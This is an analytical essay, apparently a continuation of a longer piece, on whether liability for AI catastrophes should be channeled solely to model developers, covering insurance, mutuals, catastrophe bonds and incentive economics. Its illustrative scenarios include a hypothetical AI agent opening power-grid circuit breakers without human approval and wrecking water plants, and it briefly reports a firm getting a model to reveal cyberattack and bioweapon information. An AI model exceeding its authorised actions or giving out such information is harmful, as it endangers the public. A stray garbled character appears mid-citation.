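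But market value is an estimate of future profits, and the disaster would change that estimate. After a model shut down the power grid, the government might order the developer to withdraw it, customers might leave, and lenders might refuse new loans. Lenders with data centers and chips as collateral would also collect before the victims. Shareholders would owe the victims nothing, since they can lose only what they invested.

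Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion before the blackout owes $30 billion to secured lenders. It can pay both the lenders and the victims' $100 billion in claims in full unless its value falls by more than 87 percent, to below $130 billion. If its value falls by 95 percent, to $50 billion, only $20 billion is left for the victims, and they may have to share it with other creditors. A company with many other businesses, such as Google's parent, is unlikely to lose that much of its value, but one that sells little except access to the model that failed could.

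Even when a defendant has enough assets to cover victims' claims, victims may be paid late or in an inconvenient form. The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after its equipment caused wildfires. It agreed to pay the victims $13.5 billion, about half of it in its own shares, so the amount they received depended on its stock price. The shares were at first worth less than the settlement assumed.

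A developer's high stock price today is a reason to expect the company to pay victims in most disasters, but it doesn't guarantee payment in the worst ones. The nuclear treaties, by contrast, require operators to arrange financial security for compensation in advance.

### When the developer is out of reach

Exclusive liability gives victims the least when the developer is abroad or no longer exists. Suppose a foreign company publishes a model's weights and closes two years later. An American firm worth $3 billion uses the model to run an agent for city water systems and stops checking the agent's work. The agent wrecks several treatment plants, at a cost of $5 billion.

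Under exclusive developer liability, victims recover nothing, because the only company they can sue is gone and the firm that ran the agent is immune, even though its carelessness would be easy to prove. Under ordinary negligence law, they could collect up to $3 billion from the firm. The ARCH Act preserves existing claims, so they could still do this. Under the AI LEAD Act, the firm would take the developer's place, so victims could collect the $3 billion by proving a defect in the model, without proving that the firm was careless. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity, but a business that builds such software into its own product can be liable for it as a manufacturer.

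If the foreign developer still exists, victims may be unable to enforce their claim against it. An American court may decide that publishing weights online does not give it jurisdiction over the company, and a court in the developer's country may refuse to enforce an American judgment. Open-weight models from abroad are already a concern in Congress. 葉 reports that the British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to give dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Section 401 of the AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States before offering a system there. The agent would accept legal papers on the developer's behalf but would not have to pay its debts.

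Victims of a nuclear accident are unlikely to lose their defendant in this way, because the government designates the operator beforehand. But an American firm can download a model's weights without anyone having approved the developer. A channeling statute could copy this part of the AI LEAD Act and protect a local firm only while the developer is within the court's reach and able to pay. A judge would then have to estimate the developer's assets and the total loss before deciding whom victims could sue, and after a very large disaster the parties might dispute both figures for years.

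## Would a single liable party make AI catastrophes insurable?

Exclusive liability is much safer for victims if a large insurance policy backs the developer. Supporters say exclusivity makes such a policy easier to buy, as nuclear insurers argued for reactors. Far more companies are involved with a frontier model than with a reactor, so the benefit could be larger.

### One disaster, ten policies

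Suppose the world's insurers will risk $2 billion on any one AI disaster, and ten companies could be liable for it: the developer, a chip maker, a data supplier, a cloud provider and six deployers. Insurers have to split that limit among the ten, as they do among a reactor's suppliers, so each company gets a $200 million policy. If a disaster causes $10 billion of damage and the victims can prove a case only against the developer, they collect $200 million from insurance. If the law made only the developer liable, the victims would collect the full $2 billion.

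In practice, victims might also win against some of the others. If the developer is certain to be liable and each of the other nine companies has a one-in-five chance of being liable, victims would collect an average of $560 million in insurance money, $200 million from the developer's policy and $360 million from the rest. Exclusivity would still give them more than three times as much from the same capital.

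Insurers could instead sell every company a full $2 billion policy, but this would raise premiums because an insurer has to pay investors for the money it keeps in reserve. If the disaster has a 1-in-500 chance of happening each year, the expected claims on a $2 billion policy are $4 million a year. If investors want an extra 8 percent a year for putting $2 billion at risk, that adds $160 million. Ten such policies would cost $1.6 billion a year in payments to investors, all for the same disaster. Home insurers avoid this cost because few houses burn down in the same year, so a small reserve can back many policies.

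The saving comes from one limit per disaster, which an insurer can offer without anyone being immune from liability, as the American nuclear pool does. An AI developer could buy a $2 billion policy that also names the other nine companies, and the insurer would owe at most $2 billion, whoever lost in court. The other companies might still want their own policies in case victims claimed more than $2 billion, which would bring back some of the stacking of limits. Either immunity or a cap that protected everyone would remove that demand.

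### What insurers sell in 2026

Many insurers are trying to exclude AI from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions this year, and that state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. AIG also filed for an exclusion, but told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use it.

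Most existing policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims, according to Rosanes (2026), *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor, but that would not help after a catastrophe. Trout considers it all but certain that current policies exclude failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover the blackout whether or not they mentioned AI.

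CSIS explains the retreat with a nine-part test that insurers use to judge whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI fails three parts outright. Nobody can state the largest possible loss or how often losses will occur, and insurers cannot see which models their customers run or how carefully they run them. Exclusive liability would ease the last problem in one way, because an insurer would have to inspect a few developers instead of thousands of deployers. But it would make the developer's policy cover the deployers' mistakes. In the blackout, the developer's insurer could have read the model's test results, but it would probably not have known that the contractor let the agent open circuit breakers without approval.

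Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo sell insurance for AI risks, according to the Royal Gazette's summary of a report by the broker Gallagher Re. The limits on such specialist policies reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. Frontier developers have more cover, but not nearly enough for a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million, and Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the shortfall in its October filing for a stock market listing and warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

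The table compares these amounts with the $100 billion blackout.

| Source of cover | Amount | Share of the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI policy | $25–50 million | 0.05% at most |
| OpenAI's reported total | About $300 million | 0.3% |
| Primary insurance for one nuclear site | $500 million | 0.5% |
| Compulsory policy that Trout suggests | $2 billion or more | 2% or more |
| The most any company can buy, by Trout's estimate | $20 billion | 20% |

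The blackout's losses are large but plausible. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) puts the worldwide cost of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, at roughly $10 billion, and insurers' losses from the September 11 attacks at $32.5 billion. A 2015 study cited in Trout's 2025 article estimated the economic losses from a cyberattack on the American power grid at about $1 trillion over five years.

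Suppose exclusivity persuaded insurers to combine ten programs the size of OpenAI's into one $3 billion policy for the developer. Victims of the blackout would gain $2.7 billion of insurance but lose their claim against the cloud provider, which could have been worth about $39 billion if they proved it careless. That would be a bad trade for them, but a much better one for victims of a $3 billion disaster caused by a developer with few assets of its own, because the larger policy would pay the whole loss.

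Most proposals rely on the government to help cover the largest losses. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would combine compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for rare extreme ones. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar layered backstop but introduce it in stages. Like other layered schemes, neither requires the developer to be the only liable party.

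### Why insurers might make developers safer

Trout's argument for exclusivity relies more on what the insurer does after selling the policy than on the policy's size. An insurer that could lose $2 billion has a strong reason to inspect the developer's work and to refuse cover if it finds serious problems. But a liability insurer pays only when its customer is liable, so it can also protect itself by making harm harder to prove. According to Trout, after some cyberattacks, insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped forensic investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company. This avoided creating evidence of negligence, but it also kept the company from learning what went wrong.

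Strict liability makes that tactic less useful, because victims don't need evidence of carelessness. It also gives insurers more reason to fund safety research. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so if one insurer covered every frontier developer, a new safeguard at one of them could raise the standard for all of them and leave the insurer with more claims to pay. Trout points out that such an insurer might prefer not to fund any safety research. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for the harm whether or not the developer was careless, so it gains from any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents.

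Exclusive liability adds less. It prevents the developer's insurer from saving money by blaming the cloud provider or the contractor, which gives the insurer another reason to spend on prevention. It also shields the insurer from lawsuits over its own safety advice, but a narrower statute could do that too.

Trout cites workers' compensation as an example of clear liability working well. American states began making employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, regardless of fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Factories changed in many other ways over those years, so the decline can't be attributed entirely to insurers. The example also doesn't support supplier immunity, because an injured worker can generally still sue the maker of a defective machine.

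### The nuclear insurers

The best evidence that insurers can act as private regulators comes from American nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the compulsory primary cover, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects plants. It gives each plant a rating that can add a surcharge to its premium. According to Trout, these ratings correlate with Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry founded INPO after Three Mile Island to evaluate plants and spread good practice.

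Plant owners also have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which mainly covers damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer, so each plant owner has a financial interest in how well the others run their reactors. Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90 percent, and Trout attributes part of the decline to insurers.

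Trout also argues that insurers priced the risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they seemed to expect one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, that is one accident every four years compared with one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums also cover the cost of capital, which in the $2 billion example is forty times the expected claims. Unless the study allowed for this, insurers may have expected far fewer accidents than the study inferred.

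The nuclear record is decent evidence for specialized insurers but not for exclusive liability, since American nuclear suppliers have no immunity. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) pays plant owners for their own losses, so rules about whom the public can sue hardly affect it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is not an insurer, and government inspectors were working in the same plants throughout, so it is hard to say how much safer insurers made the plants.

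After adjusting for inflation, the nuclear pool's maximum cover is also about what it was in 1957, even though the pool has had compulsory customers, no competitors and few large claims. Its members have become more confident, since they now pass less of the risk to reinsurers. But almost seventy years of favorable conditions did not produce a much larger policy, so exclusive liability probably won't produce one for AI.

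### A mutual for developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual insurer. Members would have their own money at stake, so they would enforce safety standards, review one another's incidents and share the cost of safety research. The paper argues that ordinary lawsuits do this badly because most end in settlements that lawyers draft, without experts investigating what went wrong.

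Trout, Dattani and Kvist all have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that develops safety standards, audits and risk models for insuring AI. Kvist is its chief executive and co-founder, and Dattani is also a co-founder, according to their article *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Trout is a research fellow there, but finished the research for the 2025 article before joining. The company would probably gain if the law required developers to buy insurance. This is a reason to look for support from people without that financial interest, but not to dismiss the argument.

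Trout's earlier work explains how a mutual might form. The compulsory insurance Trout recommends could not come from a captive, an insurer that a company owns to cover itself. Google and Microsoft already have captives, but a captive has little power to restrain its parent. Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, and that they might refuse to sell more than about $500 million. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford.

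If insurers would not sell enough coverage, developers would have to cover one another through a mutual insurer. If developers would not cooperate, the government could force insurers to form a joint company like the nuclear pool. Trout expects a joint company to cost more and prevent fewer accidents than a mutual, so the threat of one might push developers to form a mutual.

Shipping shows that mutual insurers can handle large liabilities. Shipowners formed the first mutual club in 1855, when ordinary insurers did not want to cover new liabilities for injured crew and passengers. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) reports that twelve clubs now insure more than 90 percent of the world's large commercial ships. The clubs share any claim above $10 million and jointly buy reinsurance up to $3.1 billion, and members promise to cover claims beyond that, up to about $9 billion.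 A club can raise a careless owner's fees or refuse to cover it. Shipping law makes the shipowner the main liable party for oil spills, but not for most of the other claims the clubs pay.

Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and hiring, with both developers and deployers as members. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would recover the money from any member whose negligence caused the harm. Victims would have a single place to claim, as they do under exclusive liability, but negligent companies would still pay.

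### Too few developers to share the loss

Insurance works best when many customers face separate risks. The American nuclear insurance system spreads a large loss over 95 reactors, and the shipping clubs spread theirs over thousands of ships. A mutual for frontier developers might have five members. If each bought a $2 billion policy at a 10 percent premium, the mutual would collect $1 billion a year, and one full claim would use up two years of premiums. A $20 billion claim would cost each member $4 billion, or each of the other four $5 billion if the company that caused it went bankrupt.

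The mutual's members would also lose money at the same time. A disaster serious enough to empty the mutual would probably lower the value of every AI company, so members would have to pay when investors were least willing to lend to them. Several developers might also make the same technical mistake. Trout accepts that pooling works poorly for rare disasters and defends the mutual mainly as a way to get someone to study and reduce the risk. That is a fair reason to set up a mutual, but the mutual might still lack the money to pay for a disaster.

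Investors outside the industry could carry some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which already help insurers pay for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) explains how an AI version would work. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly return, and if a defined disaster happens, some or all of the investors' money pays for the damage. Reti and Weil suggest setting the return partly by an independent safety index, so that safer developers would pay less.

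Reti and Weil assume an expected yearly loss of 2 percent of the fund and add four to six times that amount to reward investors for uncertainty, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support a fund of $350 million to $500 million, which might later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion. Even the larger fund would cover at most 5 percent of the blackout. Investors might also demand a higher return, because AI stocks would probably crash when the bonds failed.

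Catastrophe bonds need exclusive developer liability only if the payout depends on a court finding the developer liable. Waiting for a court makes the payout accurate but slow. The bond could instead pay when an event crosses a measurable threshold or when AI losses across the whole industry reach a set total, and then it wouldn't matter to investors who was liable. However, it is hard to choose a threshold that reliably separates a catastrophe from less serious events.

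### What the skeptics say

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that liability insurance was unlikely to make AI companies safer, based mainly on evidence from cyber insurance. Cyber insurers had long struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. They set premiums largely by a company's size and industry, so a company that improved its security might save little.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and they require basic controls such as a second login step. Trout adds that even crude pricing of AI risk would do some good, because a developer that released its models more widely would pay a higher premium and might expand more slowly. Trout is right about this but concedes much of the objection, because a premium that depends on scale gives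 a developer no reason to fix a flaw its tests have revealed.

A better reason to expect AI insurance to differ from cyber insurance is that insurers could monitor their customers more closely. Cyber insurers have many thousands of customers and cannot study each one in depth, whereas an insurer of frontier developers would have only a few, each with a policy large enough to pay for a team of engineers. Having so few customers would still make losses hard to spread. The insurer would also lack accident data, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the government have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks.

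In 2022, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the more general objection that competing insurers invest too little in prevention. An insurer that pays to make its customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge less because the risk has fallen. A mutual that insured every developer would not have this problem. Trout also notes that Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can reduce losses. But developers would find it hard to leave a single insurer that charged too much or enforced a bad standard.

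Correlated losses are a problem for insurers even when liability is clear. Thousands of businesses may build on one model, so a single flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. CSIS compares this risk to terrorism or a pandemic and says that no insurer has priced it credibly. Exclusivity does help here, because liability for a catastrophic flaw would fall on one policy with a known limit instead of being spread across thousands of deployers' policies.

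But channeling liability to the developer would not stop victims from claiming on their own insurance. After the blackout, insurers could face claims under the developer's liability policy and also under the victims' policies, for spoiled goods, damaged machines and perhaps lost income. Insurers avoided this double exposure to nuclear accidents by excluding them from ordinary policies and leaving them to the pool. They are now writing similar exclusions for AI, but nobody has created a pool to cover those losses.

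### How much depends on exclusivity?

Most of the benefits that supporters attribute to a single liable party come from other rules in the same package.

| Benefit | What produces it | Does it require exclusivity? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers buy catastrophe cover at all | Compulsory insurance | No |
| The insurer knows its largest possible loss | One policy with a single limit | No, if the policy also covers the other companies |
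| Other companies don't need their own catastrophe cover | Immunity, or a cap that protects everyone | Partly; a cap could do it |
| Less spending on lawyers | Mainly strict liability | Partly; exclusivity also stops disputes over shares |
| Insurers can inspect without being sued | Protection for insurers | No |

Compulsory insurance matters most, because a developer without the assets to pay a judgment has little reason to buy cover voluntarily, whether or not its suppliers are also liable. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares compulsory cover for developers with car insurance. Car insurers fund crash-prevention ratings because they pay for the crashes, even though victims can sue any careless driver and often the carmaker too.

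A liability cap lowers premiums more directly than exclusivity does, but the policy limit already sets the most the insurer can lose. The cap mainly protects the developer's remaining assets, and those savings come out of victims' compensation. A cap as high as Trout's would reduce that compensation only slightly and save the developer little.

Trout gives no figure for how much exclusivity would reduce premiums. The 2025 case for compulsory insurance generally assumes that existing liability law, which lets victims sue everyone, stays in place. Mutual insurance does not need exclusivity either. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a rule that makes AI companies share one another's unpaid liability, and suggests it could also lead them to form mutuals, as large American law firms have done.

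Exclusive developer liability may help small deployers most. A contractor with $20 million in assets can't buy $1 billion of cover, and if its ordinary policy excludes AI, it may decide not to use the technology. If the contractor were immune from liability for catastrophes, its insurer could cover routine accidents without risking a rare, enormous loss. The argument is much weaker for a cloud provider worth $2 trillion, which could buy a large policy or pay most claims itself.

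## When does making one party pay give the others the right incentives?

A cloud provider that victims can't sue pays nothing toward the damage from a disaster, even one it could have prevented cheaply. It may still take precautions, because the developer does have to pay and can write safety terms into its contract with the provider. Economists use a simple model to work out when such terms are enough.

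Let x be what the developer spends on care each year, y what a supplier spends, and L the loss if a disaster happens. The yearly probability of a disaster, p(x, y), falls as either of them spends more. The social aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

x + y + p(x, y)L

The first two terms are the cost of care, and the third is the expected loss. The sum is smallest when the last dollar each party spends reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. A party that would bear only half the loss stops too early, when its last dollar still reduces the expected loss by two dollars. Under exclusive liability, a developer that can pay for the whole loss minimizes x + p(x, y)L, so it has the right incentive to spend on care. The supplier minimizes y alone, so it spends nothing unless the developer pays it to, or its own property and other customers give it a reason.

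### Two precautions

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The developer can take a precaution that costs $200 million a year and cuts the probability by 0.4 percentage points. The cloud provider can take one that costs $100 million and cuts it by 0.3 points.

| Precautions taken | Cost of care | Yearly probability | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
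| Neither | None | 1.0% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer's only | $200 million | 0.6% | $600 million | $800 million |
| Cloud provider's only | $100 million | 0.7% | $700 million | $800 million |
| Both | $300 million | 0.3% | $300 million | $600 million |

Both precautions are worth taking. A developer that can pay the whole $100 billion will take its own precaution, which saves it $400 million in expected damages. It will also pay the cloud provider to take the other, which saves the developer another $300 million. Any price between $100 million and $300 million leaves both companies better off, so exclusive liability does not reduce safety.

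If the developer has only $20 billion to lose, its own precaution is worth $80 million to it and the cloud provider's is worth $60 million. Each precaution costs more than it is worth to the developer, so the developer pays for neither, and the cloud provider has no reason to act on its own.

A precaution that costs c and cuts the probability of a catastrophe by d is worth buying only for a company with more than c/d to lose. This threshold is $50 billion for the developer's precaution and about $33 billion for the cloud provider's.

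| What the developer can lose | Value to it of its own precaution | Value to it of the cloud provider's | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion or more | $400 million | $300 million | Both |
| $60 billion | $240 million | $180 million | Both |
| $40 billion | $160 million | $120 million | Cloud provider's only |
| $20 billion | $80 million | $60 million | Neither |

The developer in the blackout example could pay $60 billion, which is only just enough here. It would still refuse a $250 million precaution that would reduce the expected loss by $400 million. If it could pay only $40 billion, it would pay for the cloud provider's precautions but spend too little on its own.

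Compulsory insurance raises the amount at stake, but the policy would have to be very large. A developer with $20 billion of its own would need another $13 billion of cover before the cloud provider's precaution was worth buying, and another $30 billion before its own was. Trout estimated that no company can buy more than $20 billion of cover. Insurers would also have to vary premiums widely according to the precautions taken. Faure and Vanden Borre reported that American Nuclear Insurers can lower a plant's premium by 20 percent or raise it by 30 percent according to its engineering record. At today's average premium of about $1.1 million, the best and worst plants' premiums differ by roughly $550,000 a year, far too little to pay for a $200 million precaution.

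Suppose instead that the cloud provider must pay the $80 billion that the developer cannot. The provider's own precaution is now worth $240 million to it, so it takes that precaution. The developer's precaution would save the provider $320 million and the developer $80 million. The developer would need at least another $120 million to take its precaution, so the provider can gain by paying the developer, and both companies take precautions.

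Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* reaches a similar result for ordinary products. If users can pay for the harm they cause, making only them liable is efficient. If they can't, and they are otherwise alike, it is best to make the manufacturer pay the shortfall. In the AI case, the developer corresponds to the user and the cloud provider to the manufacturer. When users differ in wealth, however, making the manufacturer pay the shortfall distorts how safe it makes the product, and user-only liability may work better. A cloud provider that sells the same security to rich and nearly bankrupt developers is in much the same position.

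Negligence law would restore less of the incentive, because victims have to prove that the cloud provider was careless. If they would succeed in one out of four disasters that the provider's precaution could have prevented, the precaution is worth only $60 million to the provider, which doesn't take it. The provider takes the precaution only if the victims' chance of success is above about 42 percent.

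### Accidents that one party can prevent

Each precaution in the example works whether or not the other company acts. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, analyze two more extreme cases, one where care by either party is enough and care by both adds nothing, and one where care by one party is useless unless the other is careful too.

When care by either party is enough to prevent an accident, only the party with the lower cost should take it. Splitting the damages equally works badly because each party has only half the loss at stake. It is better to name one liable party in advance, even if it is the wrong one. If the developer is liable but the contractor could prevent the accident more cheaply, the two can agree to move the liability to the contractor. This is the best theoretical case for channeling, and it depends on the two parties being able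 to bargain.

Giving the right incentives is much harder when both parties must be careful to prevent an accident. Buiten and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which a faulty sensor reading triggered the plane's anti-stall software. If the parties share the damages, a party that doubts the other will be careful has no reason to spend anything on care, since its spending alone would achieve nothing. Making one party liable does not solve this when nobody can prove who was careful. The liable party must shift some of the damages onto the other by contract to give it a reason to be careful, and then each has only part of the loss at stake.

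Buiten and colleagues conclude that giving both parties the right incentives sometimes requires them to pay more in total than the harm. Making each pay the full loss would do this, but victims would collect twice. Another option is to charge each party only for the extra risk that carelessness creates. Suppose an accident costing €1 million has a 5 percent chance if either party is careless and a 3 percent chance if both are careful. Carelessness then accounts for two-fifths of the risk, so each party owes €400,000 after an accident. At a 5 percent chance, that costs each of them €20,000 on average, which equals the expected harm that carelessness adds. The total of €800,000 is less than the loss, but a court would have to know both probabilities, and for a rare AI disaster it would know neither. Buiten and colleagues also suggest that a party unable to prove its care could owe the full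 loss, a rule that requires only good records.

Buiten and colleagues expect high-risk activities to require care from everyone involved. This is true of protecting a model's weights, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. The blackout is closer to the opposite case, because a complete fix by the developer, a human approval step at the contractor or a proper response to the cloud provider's warning might each have prevented it. Channeling would suit such an accident if the developer could identify the cheapest of these precautions and pay for it. The cheapest was probably the contractor's approval step, but the developer didn't know that its model was controlling circuit breakers.

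Trout cites this research to support choosing the developer. But Buiten and colleagues also say that several parties may have to be liable when their precautions depend on one another, and that businesses that choose to hand decisions to an AI system should bear some liability. Neither point fits well with making the developer exclusively liable.

### When a contract can repair the gap

A contract can replace the liability that channeling removes only if the developer can observe the other party's care, has enough to lose, has enough bargaining power to get the terms it needs, and deals with few enough companies to negotiate with each. The calculations above show what happens when the developer has too little to lose. The other three conditions can fail even for a developer worth $1 trillion.

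If the developer cannot check whether the cloud provider took the precaution, paying for it achieves nothing, because the cloud provider can take the $100 million and change nothing. The developer could instead ask for an indemnity, so that the cloud provider loses money in a disaster. The cloud provider takes its precaution if it would lose at least about $33 billion, and the developer takes its own if it would lose at least $50 billion. These total $83 billion, less than the $100 billion loss, so a split of $60 billion for the developer and $40 billion for the cloud provider leads both to take their precautions.

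If the cloud provider's precaution instead costs $180 million, it is still worth taking because it saves $300 million, but the cloud provider will take it only if it has at least $60 billion at stake. Together with the amount the developer needs, that comes to $110 billion. No split of a $100 billion loss gives both companies enough, so one of them skips its precaution. If the companies can adjust their care by small amounts, every split leaves both spending too little on it. An indemnity this large would also bring back duplicate insurance.

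Bargaining power often determines only who pays for the precaution. A developer whose account earns the cloud provider $500 million a year in profit can threaten to leave and get the precaution for nothing. A developer in a weaker position might pay $290 million for it, which is still less than the $300 million it saves. The deal fails when the supplier won't negotiate, as when a small developer has to accept a large cloud company's standard terms. It can also fail because only the supplier knows its costs. If the developer believes the precaution costs $50 million and offers $80 million, a cloud provider whose real cost is higher than the offer will refuse, and the developer may think it is bluffing.

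The most serious obstacle is a large number of customers. Suppose 100,000 business customers could together cut the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points if each kept a person in charge of risky actions. That reduction is worth $300 million a year to a solvent developer, or $3,000 per customer. If checking each customer costs $5,000 a year, the developer would spend $500 million to save $300 million, so it won't check. If 30 customers could achieve the same reduction, each one's precaution would be worth $10 million a year, and the developer would check them all. Standard terms cost almost nothing to write, but customers can ignore them if nobody checks. The developer might do better to build the restriction into the model or refuse some uses altogether, though refusing them loses their benefits.

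The same problem arises when several developers depend on one supplier. Suppose three developers rent from the same cloud provider, which could take a $100 million precaution that cuts each developer's yearly risk by 0.08 percentage points. With $100 billion at stake, each developer would save $80 million in expected liability, and the three together would save $240 million. None will pay the $100 million alone, and each would prefer that the other two pay. A supplier liable to all their victims would save the full $240 million.

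A contract also cannot reach someone who has no contract with the developer, such as a subcontractor or a company that downloaded published weights.

All of this assumes that the developer judges its risks correctly. Trout argues that the most successful developers will probably be those that most underestimate the danger. This is a version of the winner's curse, in which the bidder who wins an auction does so by overvaluing the prize. A solvent developer that thought the cloud provider's precaution cut the risk by 0.05 points instead of 0.3 would value it at $50 million and not buy it. Under exclusive liability, the developer's mistake determines how careful every other company is. If the cloud provider were liable too, it would have its own reason to estimate the risk, and it would take the precaution if either company got the estimate roughly right.

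### The economists' case against nuclear channeling

Faure and Vanden Borre apply this reasoning to nuclear power. They support strict liability for the operator because the victims of a nuclear accident can do nothing to prevent it. Economists call such accidents "unilateral." *An Economic Analysis of the Nuclear Liability Subsidy* (Faure and Fiore, 2009) describes them as accidents whose risk only the operator can influence. If that were literally true, channeling would do no harm, since nobody else's care would matter. But Faure and Fiore call channeling "debatable" because others may have contributed to the risk. The term "unilateral" is accurate in that victims cannot reduce the risk, but it misleadingly implies that suppliers cannot either.

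Faure and Vanden Borre say the main benefit of legal channeling is that it avoids several lawsuits over one accident. They doubt that this outweighs the weaker incentives of everyone it protects, and they cite Trebilcock and Winter (1997), *The economics of nuclear accident law*, for the same criticism. Vanden Borre had already called legal channeling an "inadequate legal construction" in the title of a 1999 essay. Neither side has measured how much channeling saves or how much it reduces care, so the conclusion rests on theory. The theory is sound if suppliers can affect the risk and contracts don't already make them careful.

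Faure and Vanden Borre prefer the American system because it also saves legal costs while leaving suppliers "still fully exposed to liability." But the operator's cover pays a supplier's damages, so in the two-precaution example the cloud provider would gain nothing from taking care under either system, except avoiding the embarrassment of a trial. Economic channeling is still better for victims who want to establish who was at fault.

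Ameye (2010), in *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*, calls channeling an "oddity" of nuclear law and asks whether it still makes sense for accidents caused by faulty reactor design or construction. The industry that channeling was meant to protect is no longer new, and reactor designers may have a larger role with new technologies. Ameye consulted both operators and builders, but too few replied to support any statistical conclusion.

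Defenders have three replies. The oldest, made in the 1959 Harvard report, is that operators will choose the suppliers with the best reputation for safety. This is plausible for nuclear power, though probably not because of liability. A French operator around 1990 owed the public at most about $10 million for an accident, so a component that cut the yearly risk of one by 0.3 percentage points would have saved it at most about $30,000 a year in expected damages. The operator also stood to lose a reactor worth billions, which gave it a much stronger reason to buy safe components. Similarly, a developer may lose customers if its model causes a disaster, but the model's weights would survive, and a developer with several products might keep most of its business.

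The Harvard report also argued that suppliers lose control of their goods after delivery, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. That argument is reasonable for a pump maker and perhaps for a chip maker, but not for a cloud provider, which runs the machines every day.

The remaining reply is that regulators already check safety. Faure and Vanden Borre agree that safety regulation is crucial in the nuclear industry and that liability only complements it, and Faure and Fiore describe very strict controls over operators. In the model, a regulator can order the supplier to spend the right amount on y if it knows that amount. This is the best of the three replies for nuclear power, but it applies poorly to AI because no safety regulator inspects AI developers and data centers the way the NRC inspects reactors.

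### Newer models of developers and deployers

Recent economic models mostly cover the developer and the business that uses its AI model. None is about catastrophes, but they show how one party's liability changes the other's behavior.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask who should pay when an AI system confidently gives a false answer, the developer or the operator (the business or professional using the system). The developer decides how much to spend on accuracy, and the operator cannot see how much it spent. An unreliable answer is right half the time, so a system that is reliable 80 percent of the time gives the right recommendation 90 percent of the time. The operator can pay to double-check the answer, which sometimes exposes an error, and then decides whether to go ahead with a risky activity.

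Making the operator liable gives it exactly the right incentives to check and to choose well, but leaves the developer no reason to improve accuracy, because buyers can't see the improvement and won't pay for it. Making the developer liable gives it that reason, but the operator may then use the system partly to shift the blame. De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability is better only when checking is essential, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough to do without checking. This supports Trout's expectation that liability should move toward developers as models improve. In between, however, a better model can lead operators to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. An agent that runs a power grid well on most days could easily be at that stage.

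They also consider making the developer liable only if the operator checked the system. Otherwise, the operator would pay for the harm. Operator liability is then the better rule in fewer cases, but a court must be able to tell whether the operator really checked.

Competition can give deployers a reason to be careful too. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026), one developer sells access to several competing firms, and each side can pay for safety training. The developer's training benefits every firm, while a firm's own training benefits only that firm. The firms generally invest more than would maximize the industry's profits, because each wants an advantage over its rivals. The developer may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates capture only part of the benefit. In the main version, only the firms pay for accidents. Tsoy finds that making the developer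 liable leads to a similar outcome, which makes sense if the fees adjust to reflect who pays. This is good evidence that the choice of defendant can matter little when the parties bargain. But the model covers errors such as toxic output and bad advice, and it assumes the firms never run out of money. Exclusive liability causes the most trouble when they can.

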